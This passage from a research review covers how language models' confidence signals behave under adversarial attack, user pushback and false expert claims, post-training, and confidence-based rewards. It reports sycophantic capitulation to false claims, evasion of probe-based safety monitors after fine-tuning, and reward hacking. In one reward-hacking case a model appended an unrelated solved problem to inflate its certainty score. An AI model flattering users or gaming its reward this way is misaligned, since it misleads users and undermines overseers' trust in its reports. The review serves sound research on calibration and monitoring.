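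Training a probe to resist the attack didn't solve the problem, because the more robust probes had lost the information that made them useful. A separate model that checked the answers worked better when the attacker couldn't reach it. Its reliability fell when the attacker could query it and collapsed when the attacker had full access. A company therefore gains some protection by using a private checking model instead of a public one. The main experiments did not test how well agreement among repeated answers would survive the attack.

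The attack may be harder to repeat with text alone. An image can change slightly in thousands of places without looking different, but the smallest possible change to a prompt is a whole character.

### False claims from users

A user can also mislead a model unintentionally and without technical skill. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, the second time adding a sentence in which a supposed expert confidently recommended a wrong option. This tests the second aim by measuring whether the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, where confidence is the probability it gives to each option.

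The published "follow rate" counts every answer that matches the false claim, even when the model had already picked that answer before seeing the claim. The table instead shows how often a model switched to the claimed answer, calculated from the detailed counts.

| Model | Accuracy without the claim | Accuracy with the claim | Switched to the claimed answer | Change in confidence in the claimed answer |
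|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 4% | 76% | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 18% | 71% | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 81% | 50% | 38% | +0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 76% | 13% | +0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 7% | no data |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 76% | 4% | +0.02 |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 93% | 1% | reported inconsistently |

The last column largely follows from the one before it, because a model that switches to an answer also gives that answer a higher probability. The model's confidence after switching matters more for a handover rule. GPT-4 averaged 95% confidence in the false answers it adopted and 87% in its correct answers. An 80% threshold would probably have let most of these false answers through.

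Celebi and colleagues conclude that models defer most on subjects where they are least certain, but their results for GPT-4 fit this poorly. The model answered 85% of international law questions correctly without the claim, but gave the expert's wrong answer on 94% of them when the claim was included.

The newer models in the table resisted much better, but multiple-choice questions are a narrow test. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), GPT-5.2 acted as a tutor and gave way to authority or social pressure in roughly 16% to 19% of cases, almost regardless of how sure the learner sounded. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. Simply stating the wrong answer, with no claim of expertise, misled them more often (58%) than appealing to authority (45%) or to what other people think (40%).

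Longer reasoning seems to help. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that models set to reason as much as possible answered correctly where they had previously deferred. In tests by Celebi and colleagues, the reasoning version of Grok-4-fast switched to the false answer on 5% of questions, compared with 24% for the version without reasoning. Confidence in the false answer rose by 0.04 in the reasoning version and 0.17 in the other. The three 2026 papers measured only whether models gave way, so they don't show whether the models' confidence dropped when that happened.

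### How confidence moves when a user pushes back

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence before and after a user tried to talk the model out of its first answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) of length-adjusted token probability rose from 0.06 to 0.26 on trivia questions and from 0.07 to 0.22 on science questions. The model had become overconfident. The ECE of its verbalized confidence rose by a similar amount on the trivia questions, from 0.22 to 0.42. The ECE of Gemma2-9B's token probability rose less, from 0.10 to 0.15.

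In 23.7% of the conversations where Llama's confidence rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so a rise in confidence did not reliably indicate a correct answer.

Uncertainty signals can also move in different directions in the same conversation. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared four of them on about 200 trivia questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered each question, and the user then rejected the answer and proposed a false one. Accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. Each cell in the table gives the value before and after the user's message.

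| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.56 → 0.73 |
| Token probability | 0.23 → 0.41 | 0.85 → 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.12 → 0.26 | 0.85 → 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.85 → 0.86 |

Token probability and the probe lost much of their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Verbalized confidence appears to have improved, but its average was only 28% before the user's message and 10% after it, far below the model's accuracy both times. A rule that hands answers to a person when confidence is below 80% would have handed over nearly all of them.

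P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer, was the only signal that kept both its calibration and its discrimination. In the 30 cases where the false answer replaced a right one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so a handover rule based on it could have caught many of the errors. P(True) may not always hold up this well. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on questions from the same trivia collection with other persuasive messages, the ECE of P(True) rose from 0.31 to 0.38.

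Tran also tested messages that contained no false answer. Average token probability rose by 0.14 when the user asked again, and by the same amount when the user told the model it was right, so praise had no extra effect. Tran attributes the rise to repetition, since a model is more likely to produce an answer that is already in the conversation. On wrong answers that stayed wrong after the question was repeated, the probe's score rose by 0.32, even for questions it had not been fitted on. Confidence in an error can thus grow without any hostile input or new evidence. The rise in the probe's score is specific to a few models. It was smaller in Llama-3-8B (0.20) and did not hold up in four others.

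Asking a model to reconsider is also an unsafe way to check it. When the user said only that the answer seemed wrong, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones. Letting the model decline to answer caught more errors, but the model also declined on many right answers. Tran offered this option on answers whose correctness had not changed when the question was repeated. The model declined on 94% of the wrong ones and 62% of the right ones. A person who reviewed every refusal would see about 147 of 195 answers, including 76 of the 81 errors. A random selection of 147 answers would have included about 61 errors.

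Misleading context can also come from a search engine. Tran gave four models a single sentence retrieved for each question. When the sentence contained the correct answer, it corrected 67% to 76% of the errors that remained after the question was repeated. When it didn't, it corrected few errors and, in the worst case, led a model to abandon 70% of its right answers. The experiment didn't measure confidence, so it doesn't show whether a handover rule would have caught the wrong answers. Checking whether a retrieved passage contains the answer would help, but a system that doesn't know the answer can't do this reliably, and in Tran's test a check made without that knowledge corrected few errors.

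Fitting the correction on whole conversations looks more promising. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's activations at each turn, including turns that follow persuasion. On trivia, this cut Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) after persuasion from 0.26 to 0.02. But the Brier score over the whole conversation, which also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved only from 0.222 to 0.200. The network may therefore have learned mainly that answers given under pressure are less reliable, and much less about which of them are wrong.

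## What does post-training do to confidence?

Post-training can change a model's confidence even when the questions stay the same and nobody attacks it. Training on human preferences usually leaves a model overconfident. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check also raises confidence, but in some tests it made confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A confidence threshold chosen before such training can therefore fail afterward, even if the signal has improved.

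### Good calibration before, worse after

The best-known early evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI compared the probability GPT-4 gave to each answer letter, A to D, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU with how often that letter was right. The two matched closely in the pre-trained model, which had only learned to predict text, but much less closely after post-training. OpenAI did not explain the change in the report or say which stage of training caused it.

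*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* offers an explanation for why models are well calibrated before post-training. Pre-training minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives 70% to its favoured answer and 30% to one alternative, but the favoured answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Changing the probabilities to 60% and 40% would reduce the loss to 0.673, so training pushes the model towards calibration. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. The explanation assumes that real models get close to this point, which is plausible after so much training.

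The explanation also requires the model to be able to predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to reach each answer. This is easy for a question about a capital city and hard for a long calculation. In more than 650 tests, the researchers sampled 50 answers per question and used the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Nearly all pre-trained models, including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. When they reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples agreed on it. Step-by-step reasoning can therefore worsen calibration without any further training.

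Post-trained models were often overconfident. The researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B to see which stage was responsible. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers and also uses cross-entropy, left calibration fairly good. Calibration became much worse after a further stage of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that the training objective causes the overconfidence, rather than post-training as such.

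### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to train on preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one people will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores answers higher for sounding sure, the language model will learn to sound sure.

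Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for this bias with about 3,000 pairs of answers, one of which people had preferred. They attached random confidence scores to the answers, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). In some comparisons, the two answers were identical except for the score. The table covers the conventional reward model ArmoRM and the DPO-trained model Tulu-2, which can rank answers as a reward model does.

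| Comparison | Outcome measured | ArmoRM | Tulu-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred against rejected answer, no scores attached | Preferred answer wins | 92% | 75% |
| Two copies of the preferred answer | High confidence wins | 97% | 60% |
| Two copies of the rejected answer | High confidence wins | 87% | 59% |
| Preferred answer with low confidence against rejected answer with high confidence | Preferred answer wins | 41% | 64% |

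ArmoRM usually gave more weight to the attached confidence score than to the quality of the answer. It rated the high-confidence copy higher in 2,884 of 2,973 comparisons of preferred answers. The bias was much weaker in Tulu-2, so its size depends on the model. The test format was also unusual, since numerical confidence scores rarely appear in reward models' training data.

Models stated higher confidence after preference training. On a set of commonsense questions, their confidence scores clustered near the top of the scale, while scores from before this training were more spread out. This comparison alone doesn't show that the reward model caused the increase, but Leng and colleagues also repeated the training with a reward model taught to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. On school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B then had an expected calibration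 error (ECE) 6.44 points lower than after ordinary RLHF, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. The higher accuracy could explain up to 2.73 points of the ECE improvement, so at least part of the rest probably came from lower confidence in wrong answers.

A second method adjusts the reward model's score without changing the model itself. It gives a higher reward for high stated confidence when an answer scores above the recent average, and for low stated confidence when the answer scores below it. Both methods use human preference as a stand-in for correctness, so a model trained this way could still learn to be confident in a wrong answer that people tend to like.

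Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, describe another mechanism, which affects token probabilities and doesn't need a biased reward model. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a model that reflected their views would give A 70% of the probability that it divides between the two. Preference training tends to overshoot:

p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)] > share of people who prefer A

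The researchers call this preference collapse and argue that it carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is right. In the models they tested, ECE was between 0.14 and 0.20 after preference training. Further fine-tuning on questions from the relevant field, such as medicine, lowered it to between 0.02 and 0.07.

Xiao and colleagues also ask when calibration can be restored without losing accuracy. They define a threshold as the highest accuracy a model can reach while perfectly calibrated. A model below the threshold can in principle become calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above it must, by definition, have some calibration error. The threshold for a given model is unknown. The useful finding, from their experiments, is that preference-trained models could usually become better calibrated without getting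 worse at the task.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) presents a way to improve a post-trained model's calibration without labelled answers, by adjusting its confidence to agree better with that of a pre-trained model. Using the much smaller Gemma-3-12B as the reference lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070. On medical exam questions, the ECE of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO fell from 0.252 to 0.054. The method requires access to a suitable pre-trained model that is itself well calibrated.

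### Why rewarding only correct answers raises confidence

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes human taste out of the process. Ma and colleagues used its most common form, GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question, here eight. Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. The training then compares every answer with its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

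If six of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73 and becomes less likely.

A question with two possible answers shows how such a reward raises confidence. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. If the model writes A with probability p, its expected reward is

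0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which is highest at p = 1. The model earns the most by always writing A, so its token probability goes to 100% although A is right only 60% of the time. Cross-entropy would have been lowest at p = 0.6. A reward for correctness therefore removes the very spread of probability that made the pre-trained model calibrated.

Ma and colleagues prove a related result about a single question with a fixed set of right answers. Expected accuracy is the total probability of those answers:

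accuracy = Σ p(y), summed over all right answers y

This total reaches its maximum of 1 when the model puts all its probability on one right answer. The main text describes every best solution this way, but in the full proof, any division of the probability among right answers does equally well. The objective therefore allows the model to collapse onto one answer but doesn't require it. The proof also assumes that the reward includes no bonus for variety.

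The training process still makes the collapse likely. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, the average change in an answer's score is proportional to p(y) × (reward − accuracy), where p(y) is the answer's probability. If two right answers have probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 and a wrong one has 0.4, accuracy is 0.6. With a reward of 1 for right answers, their scores rise in proportion to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the more common right answer becomes even more likely relative to the rarer one.

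High confidence does no harm on questions the model now always gets right, but it does when it carries over to questions the model gets wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that a model's scores change smoothly as the input changes, so a new question close to a training question will also get a very confident answer. But a small change in the question can make that answer wrong. The argument explains how overconfidence could spread to unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't predict how much.

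### The conflict between accuracy and calibration

An obvious remedy is to add a calibration term to the reward. Ma and colleagues argue that this can pull against accuracy, and they make two assumptions. The model is overconfident, meaning that its average confidence is above its accuracy, and its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. If G_acc is the direction of change that raises accuracy fastest and G_cal the one that improves calibration fastest, they show that

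G_acc · G_cal = −(slope of the calibration loss) × Cov(correctness, confidence)

Both quantities on the right are positive under the assumptions, so the product is negative and the directions conflict.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the model is 95% confident in those and 85% confident in the rest. Its average confidence is 90%. Training can lower the average to 89% by making the model choose its less confident answers more often, but those are the wrong ones, so accuracy would fall from 50% to 40%.

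The proof is incomplete, however, because it treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, when accuracy also changes during training. If the same model improves to 60% accuracy, its average confidence rises to 91%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 40 points to 31, so calibration improves. The conflict is real for a method that lowers confidence by changing which answers the model gives, but it doesn't follow that more accurate models must be worse calibrated.

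The experimental results reflect this. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on five competition and exam sets. The table gives the averages.

| Signal | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None further | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probability | RLVR | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Verbalized confidence | None further | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
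| Verbalized confidence | RLVR | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both signals because accuracy rose by 11 points. Discrimination got worse for both, and for verbalized confidence it ended up close to chance. To isolate overconfidence, the researchers also measured error only in the groups of answers where confidence was above accuracy. That error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probability but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for verbalized confidence. These figures are hard to interpret because some are larger than the ECE, which is impossible under the published formula. The researchers probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone.

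The change in the confidence values is clearer. On one competition set, the variance of token confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 as the average rose above 0.98. With that average and variance, at most about 3% of answers can fall below 80% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution. The model still got more than half of these problems wrong, so a handover rule with an 80% threshold would have missed nearly all the errors.

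Ma and colleagues propose DCPO, which gives the answer and the confidence figure separate rewards. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The words before the marker earn the usual reward for being correct. The figure after it earns

−|confidence − target|, where target = ½ × (share of the group that is right) + ½ × (1 if this answer is right, 0 if not)

When six of eight answers are right, the target confidence is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. The confidence reward affects only the confidence figure, so the model can't improve its calibration by choosing worse answers.

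DCPO reached an average ECE of 0.128 with 60.8% accuracy. The paper highlights the drop from 0.435, which was the model's ECE before any of this training. Ordinary RLVR had an ECE of 0.372, so DCPO's was still about two thirds lower. Discrimination also improved, with an AUROC of 0.914 on the 2024 set of the AIME, a difficult school math competition, compared with 0.556 for verbalized confidence after ordinary RLVR. Merging the two rewards again doubled ECE to 0.258 and lowered accuracy to 57.3%, which is the best evidence that separating them helps.

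The proof that DCPO makes a model report its true success rate requires a scoring rule like the Brier score, but DCPO's reward uses an absolute difference, which favors reporting the median target. In the example above, a model that couldn't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones would get the highest average reward by reporting 87.5%, although only 75% of its answers are right. DCPO also left large calibration errors on problems far beyond the model's ability. After DCPO, Llama-3.1-8B solved 5% of the 2024 AIME problems with an ECE of 0.367, so its average confidence was probably about 40%.

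### When calibration gets worse but ranking improves

Calibration and discrimination can move in opposite directions during training. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, both before and after further training.

| | Higher-confidence answers | Lower-confidence answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 at 70%, of which 35 right | 50 at 50%, of which 25 right | 0 | 0.60 |
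| After | 60 at 99%, of which 54 right | 40 at 95%, of which 6 right | 0.37 | 0.875 |

The model's confidence was perfectly calibrated and is now terribly calibrated, but it has become much more useful for finding errors. A rule that hands over answers with confidence below 97% would send 40 answers to a person, including 34 of the 40 errors. If the company kept an old threshold of 60%, the model would hand over nothing.

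Ma and colleagues saw a mild case of this on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. RLVR slightly raised both the ECE of token probability, from 0.077 to 0.083, and the AUROC, from 0.802 to 0.821. On two harder programming sets, AUROC rose by 0.06 and 0.13 while ECE fell, so the loss of discrimination in mathematics is not a general rule.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that the effect depends on when the system reads the confidence. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of mathematics problems. One learned from a larger model's correct solutions by supervised fine-tuning, and one learned by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's token probabilities along the way. The confidence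 measure was

confidence = −(1/k) × Σ ln p(token), summed over the k most likely next tokens

This score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other tokens then have very low probabilities. It isn't a probability of being right, so it has no expected calibration error (ECE), and the experiment measures only how well it ranks answers.

The researchers first measured the model's confidence before it had written anything and used this to predict which problems it would solve. They then had the model write many solutions to each problem and compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among the 10% of solutions with the highest average confidence. The table shows averages over four test sets.

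| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None further | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reinforcement learning produced the most useful confidence for choosing among finished solutions, but the least useful before reasoning began. The AUROC of 0.320 before reasoning means the model was usually less confident on problems it went on to solve than on those it failed. A company that used this early signal to decide which problems to send straight to a person would tend to send the ones the model could solve.

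The difference is explained by how confidence changed over the course of right and wrong solutions. After reinforcement learning, right and wrong solutions had almost the same confidence at the start and separated once the model had settled on an approach. After distillation, right solutions started with higher confidence, but wrong ones had higher confidence later. After supervised fine-tuning, confidence stayed informative for most of the solution, so it was the best signal for stopping bad attempts early. Measuring confidence over only the last 40% of each solution raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy further, to 63.5% with a vote among the top 5% of solutions.

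The gain from 57.4% to 62.8% is less certain than it looks because more than half of it comes from the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the gain was 3.5 points. The task also differs from a handover decision. Picking the best of many solutions to one problem requires only that confidence be higher for the correct solutions than for the incorrect ones. A handover rule has to compare confidence in answers to different questions, and reinforcement learning made that comparison less reliable in the mathematics tests by Ma and colleagues.

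### Ordinary fine-tuning on facts the model already knows

Companies often fine-tune a model on examples from their own field, without any reinforcement learning. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that this causes overconfidence when the examples contain facts the model already knows. They had Llama3-8B answer science questions several times to sort them into known and unknown, then fine-tuned it on equal-sized mixtures of the two. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions rose, both on similar questions and on two other sets. Even a mixture with one known question for every four unknown ones led to worse calibration than unknown questions alone.

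When the model was trained on known questions, its accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps but its confidence kept climbing. Higher confidence in a correct answer still lowers the cross-entropy loss. Raising the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.99, for example, reduces the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the answer. When the model was trained on unknown questions, confidence and accuracy rose together. After 600 steps, the model trained on unknown questions separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the one trained on known questions. The model trained on known questions averaged more than 85% confidence even when it was wrong.

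This is consistent with the idea that cross-entropy keeps a model calibrated, because that idea concerns the loss on new questions, while fine-tuning on a small set minimizes the loss on questions whose answers the model has already seen. The idea also fits Xiao and colleagues' success in restoring calibration by fine-tuning, if many of their specialist questions were new to the model.

Deleting the known examples is not a reliable fix. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one set and worsened it on another. Unknown facts also carry a risk of their own, since earlier work by Gekhman and colleagues found that training on them can lead a model to hallucinate. Wang and colleagues instead keep all the examples and treat them differently. Their method, CogCalib, adds a penalty on high confidence only when the model's loss on an example is low enough to suggest that it already knows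 the answer:

loss = cross-entropy + α × penalty, with the penalty applied only to known examples

For Llama3-8B, this method cut expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 57% across seven tasks compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with similar accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, ECE was also 56% lower than with temperature scaling. The method identifies known examples with about 99% accuracy in multiple-choice sets but only about 84% in open-ended ones, so it probably controls confidence less well there.

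### Does an old probe still work after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning changes the activations that a probe reads, but the probe's weights stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested the effect on linear probes that detect features of a prompt, such as harmful intent or personal information, in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan updated the models in several ways, including quantization, LoRA and QLoRA, without changing the probes. Quantization stores the weights with less precision to save memory, LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, and QLoRA does the same on a quantized model. Every probe in the table had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update.

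| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic quantization | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The damage varied greatly with what the probe detected. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of personal-information probes, compared with 8% for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that sounded alarming. A small drop in AUROC could also accompany a larger drop in detection. For harmful prompts, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share caught fell by 10 percentage points at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of safe prompts.

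Fine-tuning had mainly moved the signal to a different direction in the model's activations rather than erasing it, since new probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the original performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

Larger changes to a model don't always do more damage. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four pre-trained models and reused them on versions further trained to chat or to reason. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by no more than about 0.05 and often improved slightly. Even after a 35° rotation, 82% of the new direction's length lies along the old one (cos 35° = 0.82),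 which may be enough if the two classes were far apart. Duan's probes for the same kind of request were also stable.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared pre-trained and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The internal direction that separates true statements from false ones, which is close to an uncertainty signal, was very similar in both versions, and the one found in the pre-trained model still worked in the post-trained one. The direction associated with refusing a request transferred poorly, presumably because refusal is largely learned in post-training. The paper also tested whether the change in confidence comes from "entropy neurons", which help control how widely a model spreads its probability. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so the cause must be elsewhere in the network.

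The researchers supplied the true and false statements, whereas an uncertainty probe usually has to judge an answer the model is about to give or has just given. That difference may matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes that read information about a text's authorship. The probes lost little when moved between pre-trained and post-trained models if they were applied at the positions of the text itself. They transferred only partly, and in one case hardly at all, at the final position, where the model forms its answer and where many uncertainty probes are applied. In four of six model families, even new probes trained at that position performed worse on at least one set of texts after post-training.

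None of these experiments fitted a probe to a model's own right and wrong answers and then tested it after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning poses an extra difficulty for such a probe because it changes which questions the model gets right. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. It used probes to forecast a model's success on test questions as pre-training continued. One probe design kept an AUROC of about 0.75 from an early version of the model to the last, while the AUROC of another fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

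## What happens when confidence itself is rewarded?

In training, developers can reward a model for being confident regardless of its answer, or for stating a confidence that matches its chance of being right. Rewarding confidence regardless of the answer usually raised accuracy for a while, but with longer training accuracy fell while confidence kept rising. Rewarding accurate confidence improved calibration, but under some reward formulas a wrong answer given at 0% confidence earned a higher reward than an honest attempt, and models learned to give such answers.

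### Certainty as the reward

RLVR needs an answer key or a set of program tests. Many tasks have neither, so developers look for rewards they can compute from the model's own output. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that a reward becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence, and a reward for certainty doesn't depend on any independent evidence.

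One such reward is self-certainty. At each token, it measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely:

self-certainty = −(1/n) × Σᵢ (1/V) × Σⱼ ln[V × pᵢ(j)]

Here n is the length of the answer, V is the vocabulary size, and pᵢ(j) is the probability of vocabulary token j at step i. The formula does not use the correct answer. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, probabilities of 25% each would score 0, a split of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% would score 0.43, and a split of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would score 2.08.

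Entropy minimization rewards the model for low entropy in its next-token probabilities. In the same three cases the entropy is 1.39, 0.94 and 0.17 nats, so the reward is again highest when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token.

### Intuitor

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) made self-certainty the only reward in a method called Intuitor. The model writes seven answers to each problem, and training makes the answers with above-average self-certainty more likely, using the same group comparison as GRPO.

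"Learning to Reason without External Rewards" introduces Intuitor, a method that rewards a model for confidence in its own output instead of for correct answers. After Qwen2.5-3B was trained this way on 7,500 mathematics problems, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% after training with the answer key. On programming problems, which neither version had trained on, the Intuitor version did better (15.3% against 8.5%). Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to write usable answers. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on school mathematics, but before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

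The researchers also optimized self-certainty directly, changing the weights in whatever way raised it. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, while Intuitor stayed stable. This is probably because direct optimization can raise the score by sharpening the probabilities at every token, whatever the text says. Intuitor uses the score only to rank answers the model has already written, so an answer is rewarded only for scoring higher than others in its group. This still raises certainty, but less directly.

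The results also depended on which model computed the score. When a fixed copy of the original model did so, the model being trained learned, after about 100 updates, to raise the average certainty by adding an unrelated, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Answers grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current model scored its own answers, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that a score that changes with the model prevents this kind of exploitation.

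Stability also depended on the training settings. Larger models collapsed at the start of training until the researchers simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled 16 answers per problem.

Entropy minimization did worse than Intuitor. Low entropy often goes with repetition, because the next word of a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Qwen2.5-1.5B trained this way ended up producing the same character whatever the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B reached about the same peak accuracy as with Intuitor, but its accuracy then declined steadily, while accuracy with Intuitor stayed level.

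### How long the gains last

Intuitor's reward also fails with longer training. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it to train three models, all of which improved early and then got worse. For Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, self-certainty rose while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards of this type, including self-certainty, two forms of entropy and agreement with the majority answer. Accuracy rose and then fell with every one. Even when the researchers combined the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data. Degradation was slowest with self-certainty and majority agreement. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to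 very short answers, because that probability shrinks with length. The entropy rewards led to repetition.

They explain the pattern as sharpening, in which training strengthens whatever the model already prefers. With majority agreement as the reward, one full update changes the probability p of the favourite answer to

new p = m × p / (m × p + 1 − p)

where m is a number above 1 that depends on the training settings. If m is 2 and the favourite starts at 40%, it goes to 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91%. A real update covers only part of each step. The calculation is the same whether the favourite is right or wrong.

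Sharpening can account for the early gains as well as the collapse. If a model's most likely answer is right but the model gives it only 60% of the time, sharpening raises accuracy on that question towards 100%. Once accuracy on such questions is near 100%, there is little left to gain. To test the idea, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. Its most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its original answer.

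Training on some problems can also affect how a model performs on others. A model trained on six problems where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. Training on small sets of problems also avoided collapse.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four certainty rewards on programming in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, which shares two authors with the Intuitor paper. The best early result was 16.6% of problems solved after 30 updates, slightly above the 15.4% that ordinary RLVR reached after 100. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% after 200 updates. Solutions shrank from about 7,300 tokens to 1,050 or fewer by update 100, and average self-certainty rose from 23.8 to at least 30.6, compared with 24.5 under RLVR.

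As certainty rose, it also became a worse uncertainty signal. Scores went up for both right and wrong solutions and separated the two less well than after RLVR. Zhao and colleagues had reported the opposite for mathematics, where self-certainty separated right from wrong better after Intuitor than after RLVR. The two studies used different models and subjects, so comparing them doesn't show why the results differ, but Jin and colleagues measured after 105 updates, when the collapse was well under way. A threshold chosen before such training would probably accept nearly every solution.

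The damage is also hard to undo after longer training on self-certainty. A model trained on self-certainty for 50 updates solved 15.1% of the problems after 40 further updates with RLVR, about as many as a model trained with RLVR from the start. A model trained on self-certainty for 105 updates reached 12.0% after the same 40 updates. When a model's probabilities are this concentrated, its sampled answers are nearly identical, so comparing them within a group provides little training signal.

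Lu and colleagues propose a more selective reward, given only to answers that beat at least three quarters of the other answers to the same problem. Each comparison covers several levels of certainty, from the tokens the model is most certain of to those it is least certain of. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an average accuracy of 39.2% on 12 benchmarks at the end of this training, against 34.5% for the best Intuitor version and 24.0% for the original model. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy still fell from a peak of 46.6% to 45.3% at the end. These figures don't show whether the models are still less certain when they are wrong. Stopping training when accuracy peaks also requires labelled problems, which the approach was meant to avoid.

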